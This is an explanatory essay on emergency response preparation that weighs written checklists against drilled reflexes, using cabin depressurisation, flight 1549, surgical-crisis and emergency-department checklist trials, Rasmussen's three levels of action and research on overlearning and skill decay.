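# Written Emergency Procedures and Trained Reflex in Fast-Moving Incidents

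## The stages of an emergency response and how they are prepared

An emergency procedure is a set of actions, fixed in advance, for stopping a failure before it does serious harm. Pilots, anaesthetists, reactor operators and the engineers who run large computer systems all rely on such procedures, which can be prepared in three ways. A *written procedure* is a list of steps, on paper or on a screen, that a responder reads during the emergency. A *trained reflex* is a response that someone has drilled until its cue triggers it with little deliberation. *Automatic protection* is a device or program that acts when a preset condition is met, without waiting for a person.

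Most organisations use some mixture of these, and they disagree mainly about who or what should act first when there are only seconds to spare. Airlines print their mixture in cockpit handbooks, which makes aviation a convenient example. People who have to stop a faulty automated system, such as an AI agent, face a similar choice.

### Four stages and a time budget

A response has four stages: somebody notices that something is wrong, diagnoses what it is, decides what to do, and acts. The *time budget* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the point after which action no longer prevents the harm. If T stands for the time budget, the response can succeed only when

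t(noticing) + t(diagnosing) + t(deciding) + t(acting) < T

Meeting this condition does not guarantee success, since a crew can finish in good time and have done the wrong thing.

The same fault can leave very different amounts of time to respond. *Training Tip*, advice for student pilots from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), compares two engine failures in a light aircraft. In the first, the engine stops at 500 feet, shortly after takeoff. An aircraft that sinks at 500 feet per minute in its best glide will reach the ground in a minute at most, and the pilot has to lower the nose at once to keep the wing from stalling (losing its lift). In the second, the engine stops at cruising height. The pilot again lowers the nose and turns towards somewhere to land, but may then have time to take out a checklist and attempt a restart. At the same rate of descent, a glide from 5,000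 feet would last ten minutes.

Different kinds of preparation shorten different stages of the response. A warning horn helps people notice a problem sooner, and drilling helps them decide and act faster. Neither does much for a fault that is hard to diagnose, such as a fuel leak, which aircraft sensors do not detect directly. Burian (2014) points out in *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, a NASA study of airline handbooks, that the crew may see only a warning that the fuel tanks are out of balance and have to work out the leak from there. Reading a checklist takes time, but some of that time goes into diagnosis, because many checklists open with a short description of the condition they are for so that pilots can confirm they have the right one.

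### Loss of cabin pressure at cruising height

Airliners often cruise at around 35,000 feet, where the outside air is too thin to keep a person alert for long. If the cabin loses pressure, the crew has only a short time to respond. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this period the time of useful consciousness and gives figures for it in *Aircraft Operations at Altitudes Above 25,000 Feet Mean Sea Level* (2015). This is very nearly a time budget, since it runs from the interruption of the oxygen supply to the moment when a person is "no longer capable of taking proper corrective and protective action".

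The FAA estimates that a pilot at 35,000 feet has 30 seconds to a minute of useful consciousness without supplemental oxygen, or 15 to 30 seconds after a sudden loss of cabin pressure. These figures are averages and individuals vary widely, so the FAA advises pilots to assume the lower value. It also warns that a pilot's performance may suffer immediately, well before loss of consciousness.

T is therefore 15 seconds. The FAA allows five seconds or less for putting on the oxygen mask, which leaves ten seconds for everything before it. The table compares a crew that reaches for the masks from memory with a crew that looks up the procedure first. Only the five-second figure comes from the FAA; the other times are illustrative assumptions.

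| Stage | Masks from memory | Handbook first |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the bang and the fog | 2 s | 2 s |
| Diagnosing a loss of pressure | 2 s | 2 s |
| Deciding what to do | 1 s | 20 s (finding and reading the page) |
| Putting on the mask | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 10 s | 29 s |

The crew that reads the handbook first needs almost twice the time it has. Even with the more generous figure of 30 seconds, it would finish with only one second left and would have been reading while short of oxygen. At 25,000 feet, the lower figure after a sudden loss of cabin pressure is 90 seconds, which would have given the same crew enough time.

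Putting on the oxygen mask is a good action to memorise for two reasons besides speed. First, hypoxia, or oxygen starvation, impairs people more on new tasks than on ones they have practised, according to the FAA, which recommends practising with the mask from time to time. Second, the action requires hardly any diagnosis. It is the right response to a leaking door seal, a lost window or a failed pressurisation system. It also suits hyperventilation, or breathing too fast, which can feel much like hypoxia, because the treatment for both is to breathe pure oxygen slowly.

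Once the oxygen flows, recovery usually takes seconds and the 15-second limit no longer applies. The crew can descend, preferably to below 10,000 feet, and open the written procedure.

A slow leak disrupts this arrangement at the first stage because there may be no bang or fog to alert the pilot. One symptom of hypoxia is euphoria, a false sense of well-being that the FAA thinks is probably the most dangerous symptom. Even a pilot perfectly drilled in putting on a mask may never reach for it. For this reason, the FAA considers a slow loss of pressure at least as dangerous as a rapid one. The remedy is a better alarm, and many pressurised aircraft have a warning that goes off when the cabin air becomes as thin as the air at 10,000 feet.

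### Memory items followed by a checklist

Aviation crews usually handle other emergencies the same way as the masks, performing a few memory items and then turning to a checklist. A *memory item* is a step that a responder must do from memory before anyone opens the written procedure. According to Air Facts Journal's *Checklist vs. memory items* (2021), pilots in training have to recite these steps word for word, or perform them in a simulator, in the exact order. The article suggests that the custom came from the military, where a fighter pilot alone in the cockpit had nobody to read a checklist aloud, but offers this only as a guess. The FAA's test standard for private pilots, which AOPA quotes, takes the same approach. Where reading a checklist would be "impractical or unsafe", the examiner assesses the memory items first and the checklist once conditions allow.

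The number of memory items varies widely between airlines. Burian examined 11 sets of emergency checklists from seven North American airlines, covering five types of aircraft. Each set held 162 to 383 checklists, of which 1 to 22 included memory items. The total number of memory items in a set ranged from 1 to 87. Differences between aircraft must account for some of this variation, but its size suggests that airlines also disagree about how much they can ask of a pilot's memory, which acute stress can impair.

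In the mid-to-late 1990s, some airlines began issuing quick reference cards, which gather the urgent steps for every emergency in one place, often on the cover of the handbook. At these airlines, pilots may read their "memory items" from the card. Other airlines keep memory items as steps that pilots must memorize and add a category, "immediate action items", for slightly less urgent steps that pilots usually read from the card. Because airlines use these labels differently, a count of memory items does not always measure how much pilots have to remember.

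Electronic checklists reduce the effort of reading in another way. When the Airbus A320's monitoring system detects a fault, it displays the matching checklist, so the crew doesn't have to find the page. It can do this only for conditions its sensors detect. Across the 11 sets, between 13 and 36 percent of the checklists were for conditions that trigger no alert of their own, and pilots have to think of those checklists themselves.

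Once a checklist is open, a crew can either read each step before doing it or do the steps from memory and then read the list to check them. *Checklist usage*, a manual from Austin Peay State University's flight school, gives an example of reading first. The pilot who is not flying reads out an instruction to set the engine to 2,000 revolutions per minute. The pilot flying moves the throttle and repeats the figure, and the other pilot confirms it before going on to the next line.

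Routine flying mostly works the other way round. The FAA's *AC 120-71B*, a 2017 advisory circular on cockpit procedures, describes how pilots set up the aircraft from memory in a practised sequence called a flow, then run a shorter checklist that covers the most critical items and confirms that they did the flow correctly. The terminology varies between sources. *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023), from the aviation news publisher AIN, contrasts "challenge and response" with the "do-list", while the FAA uses "do-verify" for checking afterwards and "challenge-do-verify" for reading first.

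The FAA wants crews to read each step of an emergency procedure before performing it. PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a briefing for aircraft operators, quotes the FAA's instruction to inspectors not to approve do-verify for an emergency procedure unless the operator has substantial evidence that the method works for that procedure. The rule permits pilots to work from memory when there is plenty of time and restricts it when there is little, because they perform the routine flows on every flight but may go a whole career without performing some of the emergency steps outside a simulator. Memory items are the exception, and the crew can check them against the card or checklist that follows.

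### Rasmussen's three levels of action

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who worked at an atomic-energy laboratory, proposed the best-known account of how these kinds of action differ. Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts that he had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits. His *Skills, Rules and Knowledge* (1983) divides the behaviour of skilled operators into three levels.

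Skill-based action runs smoothly and without conscious control once a person has formed the intention, as in riding a bicycle. People generally cannot explain how they do it or what information they use. In rule-based action, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule. The rule may come from experience, instructions or earlier problem-solving, and the person can usually state it. Knowledge-based action is needed when no rule is available. The person has to set an explicit goal, reason from a mental model of how the system works, and compare possible plans in thought or by trial and error.

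The level at which people respond directly affects how much of the available time they use. In Rasmussen's diagram, a rule-based response goes from recognising a state of affairs to the task associated with it and then to the stored rule for that task, so diagnosing and deciding amount to little more than finding a match. A knowledge-based response is slower because people have to identify the problem, choose a task and plan it as separate steps. Emergency preparation is largely an effort to keep people from having to respond this way.

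A written procedure is at the rule-based level. The rule is on paper instead of in someone's head, and engineers did the knowledge-based reasoning behind it earlier, when they had time. A newly learned memory item is also rule-based, since the pilot can recite it. Practice moves it towards the skill-based level, and with enough practice it becomes a trained reflex. Rasmussen says the boundary between skills and rules is "not quite distinct" and depends on training and attention. He compares his levels with the psychologist Paul Fitts's phases of learning a skill, which are cognitive, then associative, then autonomous. The scheme does not cover automatic protection because it describes people, though a preset trip is also a rule that somebody worked out beforehand.

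Written procedures and trained reflexes both depend on what Rasmussen calls signs, pieces of information that trigger or modify an action a person already has ready. A sign does not explain what is happening inside the system, and people cannot use it to reason about an unfamiliar fault. For that they need what he calls symbols, information tied to an understanding of how the system works. Rasmussen thinks people find it hard to switch between the two.

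His example is the accident at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. An operator named Frederick told Congress that he had used the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents the designers had anticipated, to interpret a high water-level reading, and had concluded that there was too much water in the system. His colleague Faust said the crew was still trying to determine which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening. These operators had written procedures and tried to use them, so the difficulty affects written procedures as well as reflexes.

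### Three positions and the questions that divide them

Supporters of written procedures argue that responders should read the steps even under pressure, because people under stress forget steps or do them in the wrong order. Supporters of drills want responders to have the first actions ready, because time may run out before anyone finds the page. Supporters of automatic protection want a machine to take the first action wherever even a well-drilled person would be too slow.

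They disagree about whether memory is reliable enough to justify the time it saves, and about what happens when a fast response answers the wrong problem. These questions correspond closely to the ways rule-based action goes wrong, which Johnson's *Rasmussen*, a lecture outline on the three levels, lists as incorrect recall of the correct rule, misclassification of the situation, and application of the wrong rule. Incorrect recall is the memory problem, and a printed page directly addresses it. The page helps less with misclassification, because a crew that has misjudged its situation may look up the wrong procedure and follow it faithfully. The FAA includes completing the wrong checklist among the common errors. An automatic device has nothing to recall, but it acts whenever its preset condition occurs, even when the condition does not mean what its designers assumed.

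## The case for written procedures

Supporters of written procedures point out that any one person rarely meets a given emergency. For example, an anaesthetist may fail to get a breathing tube into an unconscious patient and also fail to deliver oxygen through a mask. This happens in between one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 general anaesthetics, according to *Emergency Airway Management*, a review of checklists and other aids for such cases. Anaesthetists and intensive-care doctors meet the problem an average of 2.6 times in a career, and each time the patient has about a 25 percent risk of brain injury or death. Few people can reliably remember every step of a procedure they last used ten years ago.

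Stress makes recall harder still. *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) argues that operating-room teams under stress leave out key steps or fail to think of a possible cause. Burian's NASA study *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, which preceded her survey of airline handbooks, lists similar effects in pilots. Their attention narrows, they can hold less in working memory, and they struggle to drop one view of a problem for another. The steps on a printed list stay the same however frightened the reader is.

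Some emergencies also involve more detail than anyone could reasonably memorise. An injection of adrenaline into a muscle is enough for nearly all patients with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. About 0.4 percent do not respond, and 26 percent of those die, according to figures that Dryver, Forberg and colleagues (2021) cite in *Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department*. A patient who does not respond needs a second or third treatment, and the doctor has to know what the hospital calls the drug, where it is, whether to dilute it and how fast to give it. Dryver and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect staff to memorise all of this for every crisis and keep it up to date.

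Burian describes a 1996 flight in which an air-conditioning unit on a Boeing 727 shut off. The flight engineer responded without consulting the checklist, although he had no urgent reason to work from memory. The checklist called for closing the valve that lets air out of the cabin. He opened it instead, and the aircraft rapidly lost pressure. The engineer, the captain and the lead flight attendant all briefly lost consciousness. The first officer, who did have an urgent reason to act from memory, put on his oxygen mask immediately and brought the aircraft down.

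In 1924 the Philadelphia surgeon William Wayne Babcock proposed hanging a poster of the critical steps for a cardiac arrest on the operating-room wall and drilling the staff in them. Gawande and colleagues recount that the idea spread little over the next 60 years. David Gaba, Steve Howard and their colleagues at Stanford University and a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto then began writing protocols for operating-room crises, which they published as a book in 1994 and later turned into binders for veterans' hospitals across the country. In 2013, Harvard Gazette's *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* still contrasted pilots, who pull out a checklist when an engine fails, with surgical teams, whose standard practice was to rely on memory alone.

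### The surgical-crisis trial

The best-known test of the argument is *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, which Alex Arriaga and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. They recruited 17 operating-room teams of anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists from one academic and two community hospitals in the Boston area. Few surgeons volunteered, so the researchers used mock surgeons, as Hoffman notes in *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events*.

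The teams went through 106 simulated crises on a manikin, including cardiac arrest, massive bleeding, anaphylaxis and an air bubble in the bloodstream. Each team handled a randomly assigned half of its crises with checklists within reach and the other half from memory. Three doctors watched the video recordings and scored 47 key steps from published guidelines as done or not done. An outside doctor who did not know what the trial was testing rescored a random 15 percent of the material.

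Teams missed 23 percent of the steps when working from memory and 6 percent when using checklists. After adjustment for differences between teams, hospitals and scenarios, and for learning and tiredness over the day, a team with a checklist was a little over a quarter as likely to miss a step (relative risk 0.28, 95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42). All 17 teams did better with the checklists. The checklists also helped in cardiac arrests, for which standard treatment sequences already existed.

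Small differences per step add up over a whole treatment. Malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to certain anaesthetics, had seven key steps in the trial. If a team misses each step with a probability of 23 percent, independently of the others, its chance of completing all seven is

0.77⁷ ≈ 0.16

If a team has a 6 percent chance of missing each step, its chance of completing all seven is 0.94⁷ ≈ 0.65. This calculation is only an illustration, because a team that misses one step is probably more likely to miss another, and the 6 percent rate is an average over all the crises.

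The researchers measured which steps teams completed on a manikin, so they could not measure survival. Following the guidelines more closely should help patients, but the trial does not show by how much. It also compared checklists only with what teams already remembered. It did not include a group that had drilled the same seven steps the week before, which might have done much better from memory.

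The time scale was also long compared with that of a cabin losing pressure. The main score recorded whether a team did a step, so it provides little information about speed, though reports of the trial mention some delays. Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis management* reports that teams without a checklist took more than a minute and a half to start chest compressions for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that pumps no blood. Hoffman mentions a delay of more than ten minutes in pacing a slow heart electrically, because the setting used was too weak. Delays like these leave time to read a card, but the trial provides no support for reading one in the first 15 seconds.

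### Crises in four emergency departments

Dryver and colleagues tested checklists outside the simulation centre, with 41 resuscitation teams in four Swedish emergency departments. The teams took part during their own shifts and in their own resuscitation rooms, where they had to find the equipment and drugs themselves. The researchers prepared eight crises, including septic shock, a life-threatening asthma attack and two kinds of poisoning. They ran each one with and without a checklist in every department and had time for 12 extra runs, for a total of 76 simulations with 138 participants.

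In simulations lasting up to 15 minutes, teams with the checklist carried out a median of 85.7 percent of the recommended treatments, compared with 38.8 percent for teams without it. The researchers found no sign that the benefit depended on the senior doctor's experience. Reviewers counted 15 dangerous or inappropriate treatments, 14 of them in simulations without a checklist.

Dryver and colleagues acknowledge that scoring teams on steps that appear on the checklist may seem circular. They reply that the checklists could still have made no difference, either because teams didn't need them or because the checklists missed the real difficulties. The count of dangerous treatments strengthens their reply, since a team cannot do well on that measure by ticking off a list.

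Teams without the special checklist could still use their ordinary aids, such as pocketbooks and the internet, and did so in 26 of their 38 simulations. Their use of these aids made no significant difference to the benefit of having the checklist. The comparison was therefore largely between searching general reference material and reading a list prepared for that crisis in that department, with the local names and locations of the drugs, on a screen that the whole team could see.

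The checklist mattered later in the crisis. Teams with and without it began their first treatments at about the same pace, and the difference became statistically clear only after seven minutes. From ten minutes on, teams without the checklist did almost nothing more, while teams with it kept adding treatments until the end. Twelve simulations without the checklist ended because the team had run out of ideas, compared with four with it.

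This pattern suggests that a crew can start from memory and then turn to the checklist without losing much. It doesn't show how long a crew would take to find the right checklist, because the investigator put it on the screen. The researchers also shortened diagnosis by telling every team that the diagnosis would be obvious from the introduction.

### Reviews, electronic aids and recent trials

The two trials fit a wider pattern. PSNet's *Cognitive aids in the management of clinical emergencies* summarises a 2022 systematic review of 13 randomised trials, in which missed steps fell from 43 percent to 11 percent with cognitive aids. "Cognitive aid" is the usual medical term for a checklist, poster or app that people consult while they work.

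More recent results are less uniform. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Impact of Two Different Cognitive Aid Bundle*, Van Haperen, Kemper and colleagues (2024) tested two layouts of the same content on 27 anaesthesia teams in three Dutch hospitals. One grouped the text in blocks that branched according to the situation. The other used a step-by-step format modelled on a Dutch air force checklist for Chinook helicopters. Teams missed 27 percent of the steps with the first and 29 percent with the second, a difference that could easily be chance, although 21 of the 27 teams chose the branched layout when given a choice. Missed steps fell from 33 percent with no aid to 21 percent with one. Practice may explain part of that drop, because every team did its scenario without an aid first and so had already worked with the manikin before using one.

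*Evaluation of a Cognitive Aid Application to Improve Non-Technical Skills* (Hölzing, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which an app did not clearly improve resuscitation. Half of the 62 teams had the app on a tablet, where it timed the heart-rhythm checks and showed when to consider the next drug. Raters scored the teams on leadership, teamwork and task handling. The median total was about 83 percent with the app and 80 percent without it, not a significant difference, though leadership scores were higher with the app. The data date from 2017, and the raters could see which teams had a tablet. Hölzing and colleagues suggest that staff practise resuscitation so often that an aid helps less. Arriaga and colleagues did find a benefit in cardiac arrests, but they counted missed steps rather than rating these skills, so the two results may not conflict.

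The evidence for written procedures is more favourable in rarer emergencies. *Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia* reports higher scores for trainees with a poster or an app than for trainees with neither. The study involved only 15 pairs, and even the pairs without an aid scored 81 percent on technical skill.

*Emergency Airway Management* covers five studies and reports that aids shortened decisions by about 45 seconds. If that holds up, an aid can sometimes save more time than it takes to consult, because people without one spend the time hesitating. Some doctors trained to cut an emergency airway in the neck hold back or don't recognise when one is needed. But five studies are not many, and the aids they cover include simple visual ones that a doctor can take in at a glance, unlike a page of text.

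### The reader, and whether anyone opens the checklist

A checklist helps only if the team uses it. Some participants in the surgical-crisis trial began with the checklist but put it down in the middle of the crisis, and Gawande and colleagues report that teams asked who should read it and when. The question of timing is whether somebody should fetch it at the first sign of trouble or only when the team has run out of ideas.

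One answer is to assign someone to read the checklist aloud. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, the plan for a study in a working emergency department, cites a simulation in which teams with access to checklists did not use them systematically. Teams performed every critical action only when an assigned member read the steps aloud. A reader leaves the leader's hands and eyes free and can notice when the team has skipped a step. In airline crews, the pilot who is not flying already fills this role, but hospital teams usually have to create it. In the Swedish trial, a nurse or a medical secretary operated the checklist, while in Hölzing's trial the team leader held the tablet and the rest of the team was not meant to follow it. This difference may help explain why one aid did so much better than the other, though the tasks and the scoring also differed.

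Staff use written aids in real emergencies much less than the trials might suggest. Clebone, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?*, surveyed the anaesthesia department of a Chicago hospital before and after it put laminated emergency cards in every anaesthesia machine and gave lectures on them. Staff recalled 335 critical events and had used an aid in about 7 percent of them. Use did not rise significantly after the cards arrived. In 30 percent of the cases where staff used an aid, they said they turned to it after the first critical steps.

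Clinicians most often said they hadn't used the card because they didn't need it or already knew what to do (117 of 334 answers). Another 33 said there was no time. Complaints that no aid was available fell from 50 to 17 after the cards arrived, so access was not the main obstacle. The survey did not check whether these clinicians had missed anything. Many may have been right that they didn't need help, but people who forget a step don't usually know it. The survey also covers only one hospital in 2016 and 2017 and relies on memory, and the department had not made cards for low blood pressure or low oxygen, two of the most common problems.

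### Where designers' assumptions fail

The main objection to written procedures is that real emergencies often do not match the ones the writers had in mind. Burian, whose study is the fullest account of this mismatch in aviation, concluded that there is no perfect checklist. She and her colleagues interviewed more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies, abnormal situations or accidents, and watched a similar number of pilots in simulators. They also read accident reports and pilots' own incident reports, and analysed checklists from over 30 aircraft manufacturers and airlines.

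Designers assume that a checklist exists for the problem a crew faces. In March 2000, as a Boeing 737 climbed after takeoff, the captain's airspeed and altitude readings began to differ from the first officer's, and then the captain's readings vanished. He looked through the emergency checklists and found none that applied. The weather was good and the crew returned to the airport, where mechanics found a badly damaged sensor vane on the outside of the aircraft.

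They also assume that the crew can read the warning signs correctly and find the right page. In 1980, the crew of a Saudi Arabian Airlines flight with a fire in the cargo hold lost several minutes looking for the cargo-fire checklist in the "Abnormal" section of the handbook, when it was in the "Emergency" section. All 301 people on board died. Burian does not claim that the checklist would have saved them.

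Crews are sometimes too busy to open the handbook. In 1988, an 18-foot section of the fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, and the crew landed 13 minutes later. In that time they completed all or large parts of 17 checklists, mostly from memory, and consulted the handbook once, to look up a landing speed. In 1989, a sudden loss of pressure on a Boeing 747 sucked the flight engineer's checklists out of the cockpit and scattered them over the first-class cabin.

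Other checklists are too long. One manufacturer's list for an electrical failure ran to 12 pages. Canadian investigators estimated that the smoke and fire checklists on Swissair flight 111, which crashed into the Atlantic in 1998, could have taken 30 minutes or more to complete, but the aircraft hit the water about 20 minutes after the crew first noticed an unusual smell.

These cases show that the hospital trials tested written procedures under favorable conditions. In the Swedish trial, the right checklist existed, someone else found it, and the patient's condition left time to use it. Because the cases come from incidents, accidents and simulator sessions, they can't show how often checklists fail on ordinary flights.

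### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 flew into a flock of birds soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five of them with serious injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (2010).

The captain called out the failure of both engines, turned on the engine ignition and started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity. He did this before he took control of the aircraft and asked the first officer to get out the handbook, as the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* describes. The first officer opened the checklist for the loss of both engines and began the first of its three parts. The aircraft had climbed no higher than about 3,060 feet. The steps for restarting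 an engine worked best at a higher airspeed, but both pilots realised they were too low to reach it by diving.

The checklist did not fully fit the situation, though the NTSB found that it was the most applicable one in the handbook and that the crew followed company procedure in choosing it. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines, which could not have worked because combustion had never stopped and the pilots could not fix the damage. The crew had no way of knowing this. The NTSB says that if they had known, they could have gone straight to the checklist items that applied.

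The accident is a better argument against that particular checklist than against reading in an emergency, though it is often used to argue the latter. The investigators thought the crew would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for a failure at low altitude, which the airline had not given them. The captain's first actions do give some support to trained reflex, since he had the power unit running before anyone opened the handbook.

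### Shorter checklists with the urgent steps first

Supporters respond to these cases by proposing changes to checklist design. After flight 1549, the NTSB called for manufacturers to write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude and for airlines to adopt it. It also called for guidelines on the length of emergency checklists, the time they take and the order of their critical items, such as starting the auxiliary power unit. Crews may not reach an urgent item in time if it appears late in the checklist.

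The guidelines were also to cover "opt outs or gates", points at which a crew can leave a checklist that doesn't fit or skip the rest of a section. Burian recommends something similar for long checklists. A smoke and fire checklist might include instructions at several points to abandon it and concentrate on landing if the fire is out of control or the ground is close. On Swissair 111, such an exit would have relieved the crew of any duty to finish the checklist, although it could not have given them more time. Burian also recommends that checklists include instructions for when every step has failed, which few did.

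How quickly a crew can find a checklist depends partly on how the handbook is organized. Burian suggests listing air-conditioning smoke under both "A" and "S" in the index and printing the checklist in two sections of the handbook. She also wants each checklist tried at a table and then in a simulator by ordinary airline pilots who didn't help write it, because writers who know every item by heart have trouble seeing what is confusing.

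Stress can make even arithmetic too hard. Burian watched crews struggle to multiply a landing distance by factors such as 1.725, and some instructors told them to just double the distance. A table with the distances already worked out would remove the problem, but it would make the page longer.

These remedies can conflict, because a checklist can be short if it covers one narrow situation, but then the handbook needs more checklists. Airline handbooks already hold hundreds, and each extra one makes the right page a little harder to find in a paper handbook. The Dutch comparison also gives some reason to doubt how much layout alone can achieve, at least for emergencies the staff already know well.

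Burian accepts that better design can do little for a crew too busy to open the handbook, and leaves those cases to training. The NTSB took the same view after flight 1549. Alongside the new checklist, it asked for airlines to have pilots practise losing both engines at low altitude in the simulator, including making decisions and dropping less important tasks.

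## The case for drilled responses

Supporters of drills argue that enough practice of the right kind lets a person act on a cue without stopping to think, which saves time and leaves attention free for the rest of the problem. In the 1970s, the American psychologists Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider showed that whether practice has this effect depends on the cue as much as on the number of repetitions.

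### Practice with a consistent cue

*Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) describes experiments in which each participant memorised up to four characters and then watched 20 displays in quick succession, each showing up to four characters. Participants then reported whether any of the memorised characters, the targets, had appeared among the others, the distractors.

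In one version, which the researchers called consistent mapping, a target character never appeared as a distractor on any trial. For example, a participant might always look for digits among consonants. In the other version, varied mapping, the roles changed from trial to trial, so a participant might have to find a J on one trial and ignore it on the next.

With varied mapping, people did much worse when they had more characters to remember and check. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that people were comparing the characters one at a time, which takes attention and effort. With consistent mapping, the targets seemed to draw attention to themselves. The number of characters made almost no difference, and every consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one.

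Because people already know digits from letters, the researchers ran another experiment to watch the skill develop from scratch. Four new participants looked for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half, with each display lasting 200 milliseconds. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets they found rose from just over 50 percent to about 90 percent, and false alarms fell from about 12 percent to 3 percent. They reported rehearsing the target letters in their heads for roughly the first 600 trials, after which they only glanced at them. When the researchers cut each display to 120 milliseconds, participants still found about 82 percent of the targets. The researchers estimated that deliberate searching would have needed displays of 600 to 800 milliseconds to do as well.

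The researchers then swapped the two sets of letters and told the participants. Performance fell well below its level on the first day, before anyone had practised. Participants had originally needed about 900 trials to reach 90 percent, and after the swap they needed about 2,100. They knew the new rule, but their attention kept going to the old targets.

The experiment had only four participants and used a safe task with letters, so it can't show how a pilot will behave with an engine on fire. It does suggest checking whether a drill's cue always calls for the same action, because a response trained that way becomes automatic and is then hard to suppress or replace. Putting on an oxygen mask when the cabin loses pressure meets this condition about as well as anything in aviation.

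Stall training has met this requirement less well. Air Facts Journal complains that pilots practising stall recovery must perform actions in a set order, which can differ from one aircraft course to another. The FAA has also been moving away from asking pilots to lose as little height as possible, and towards having them lower the nose and regain speed even if they lose height doing so. Pilots who thoroughly learned the older priority now have to unlearn it, and the letter experiment suggests that this may take longer than learning it did.

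Drilled steps can also cue one another. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes explain in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations* that when pilots always do a series of steps in the same order, finishing one prompts the next. They read 1,299 incident reports submitted by airline crews and others in 2001 and found 75 that described a memory failure by a pilot. In 74 of these, the pilots forgot to do something they had intended to do, usually because something had interrupted the routine or removed the usual prompt. In the other, the pilot recalled the wrong information. In 14 cases, pilots did something habitual instead of what they had intended, as when a crew accepted a route change but flew the usual route.

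This is encouraging for drills, since experienced pilots seem to rarely forget how to do a well-practised task. But crews submit these reports voluntarily, and most of the tasks were ones they perform on every flight. Engine fires are too rare for the response to become a habit unless somebody arranges practice.

### How much practice, and how often

*Overlearning* means continuing to practise a task after first getting it completely right. Military instructors had long believed in it when *Effect of Overlearning on Retention* (Driskell, Willis and Copper, 1992) pooled the published experiments and found a moderate benefit. The benefit varied with the amount of extra practice, the type of task and the time that passed before the test.

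*The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention* (Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues, 2005) reports an effect of 0.753 standard deviations for the 11 studies of mental tasks. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person who overlearned would do better than about 77 percent of those who had practised less. That is a substantial gain for people who already seemed to know the material.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) suggests several reasons why overlearning, or practising a skill beyond the point of proficiency, may help people retain it. Extra repetitions may strengthen the link between cue and response, give trainees more feedback and reduce the concentration the task demands. They may also make trainees more confident and so less anxious when they have to perform the task. In one experiment the paper cites, people who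 had overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun lost less of the skill afterwards.

The pooled result is limited evidence about emergencies. Arthur and colleagues point out that only one of the studies Driskell and colleagues collected used what they call a natural task, such as typing or flying on instruments. The rest used artificial laboratory tasks.

The benefit also fades. Driskell and Mullen (1995), in *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments*, a summary for the US Army, estimate that it lasts about five or six weeks and recommend further training every three or four. It fades less for physical tasks, which favours drills in which trainees handle the controls. The estimate is shaky for mental tasks, because none of the 11 studies tested anyone after more than four weeks.

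Rohrer and colleagues therefore ran longer tests. In the first, 130 students learned which countries ten obscure cities were in, going through the list either five or 20 times. A week later, the students who had done 20 rounds remembered 70 percent, and those who had done five remembered 31 percent. After nine weeks, they remembered 24 and 17 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a second experiment, on the meanings of rare words, the advantage of extra practice had disappeared by the fourth week.

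These results are evidence against one long session followed by months without practice, but not against regular drills. Rohrer and colleagues use "overlearning" only for extra practice within the same session, and they accept that mastering something helps people remember it. The practical question is whether an organisation can repeat the drills often enough. Airline pilots generally return to the simulator once or twice a year. According to *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review of 457 reports, people who don't use a practical skill lose half of their gain in accuracy in about six and a half months.

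### Bold print and the morning stand-up

The US Air Force used daily repetition to teach emergency responses. The most urgent steps in its emergency checklists were in bold print, and pilots had to know them word for word. In *Immediate Action!*, an article for business pilots, James Albright (2017) describes the drill from his time as a student on the T-38 jet in 1979. Each morning an instructor picked a student and described an emergency. The student had to stand at attention and recite the steps in front of the squadron, an audience meant to add some artificial stress. Anyone who missed a word or changed the order came off the flying schedule for more ground training.

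Students had already encountered the method on a smaller jet, the T-37, which they had to be able to recover from a spin. The recovery procedure was six lines and 43 words long. Albright's instructor told him to write it out by hand at every spare moment until he had it completely right, and then to keep writing it out a few times a day, a form of overlearning spread over weeks rather than done in one session.

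Spins in the T-37 training jet are a good argument for memorizing emergency procedures. The aircraft fell about 550 feet in each turn of a spin, and each turn took about three seconds. A pilot who spent 20 seconds finding and reading a page would lose about 3,700 feet before starting to recover. Reading would also be hard while spinning.

On Albright's last cross-country flight in the T-38 course, a fire light came on just as he reached a speed too high to stop safely on the runway. He carried out the bold-print steps automatically and the light went out. He thinks the morning ritual paid off, and several retired military pilots who commented on the Air Facts article credit bold print with saving their lives. Pilots whose drilled response failed are less likely to have survived to comment, so these accounts can show that the method sometimes works, but not how often.

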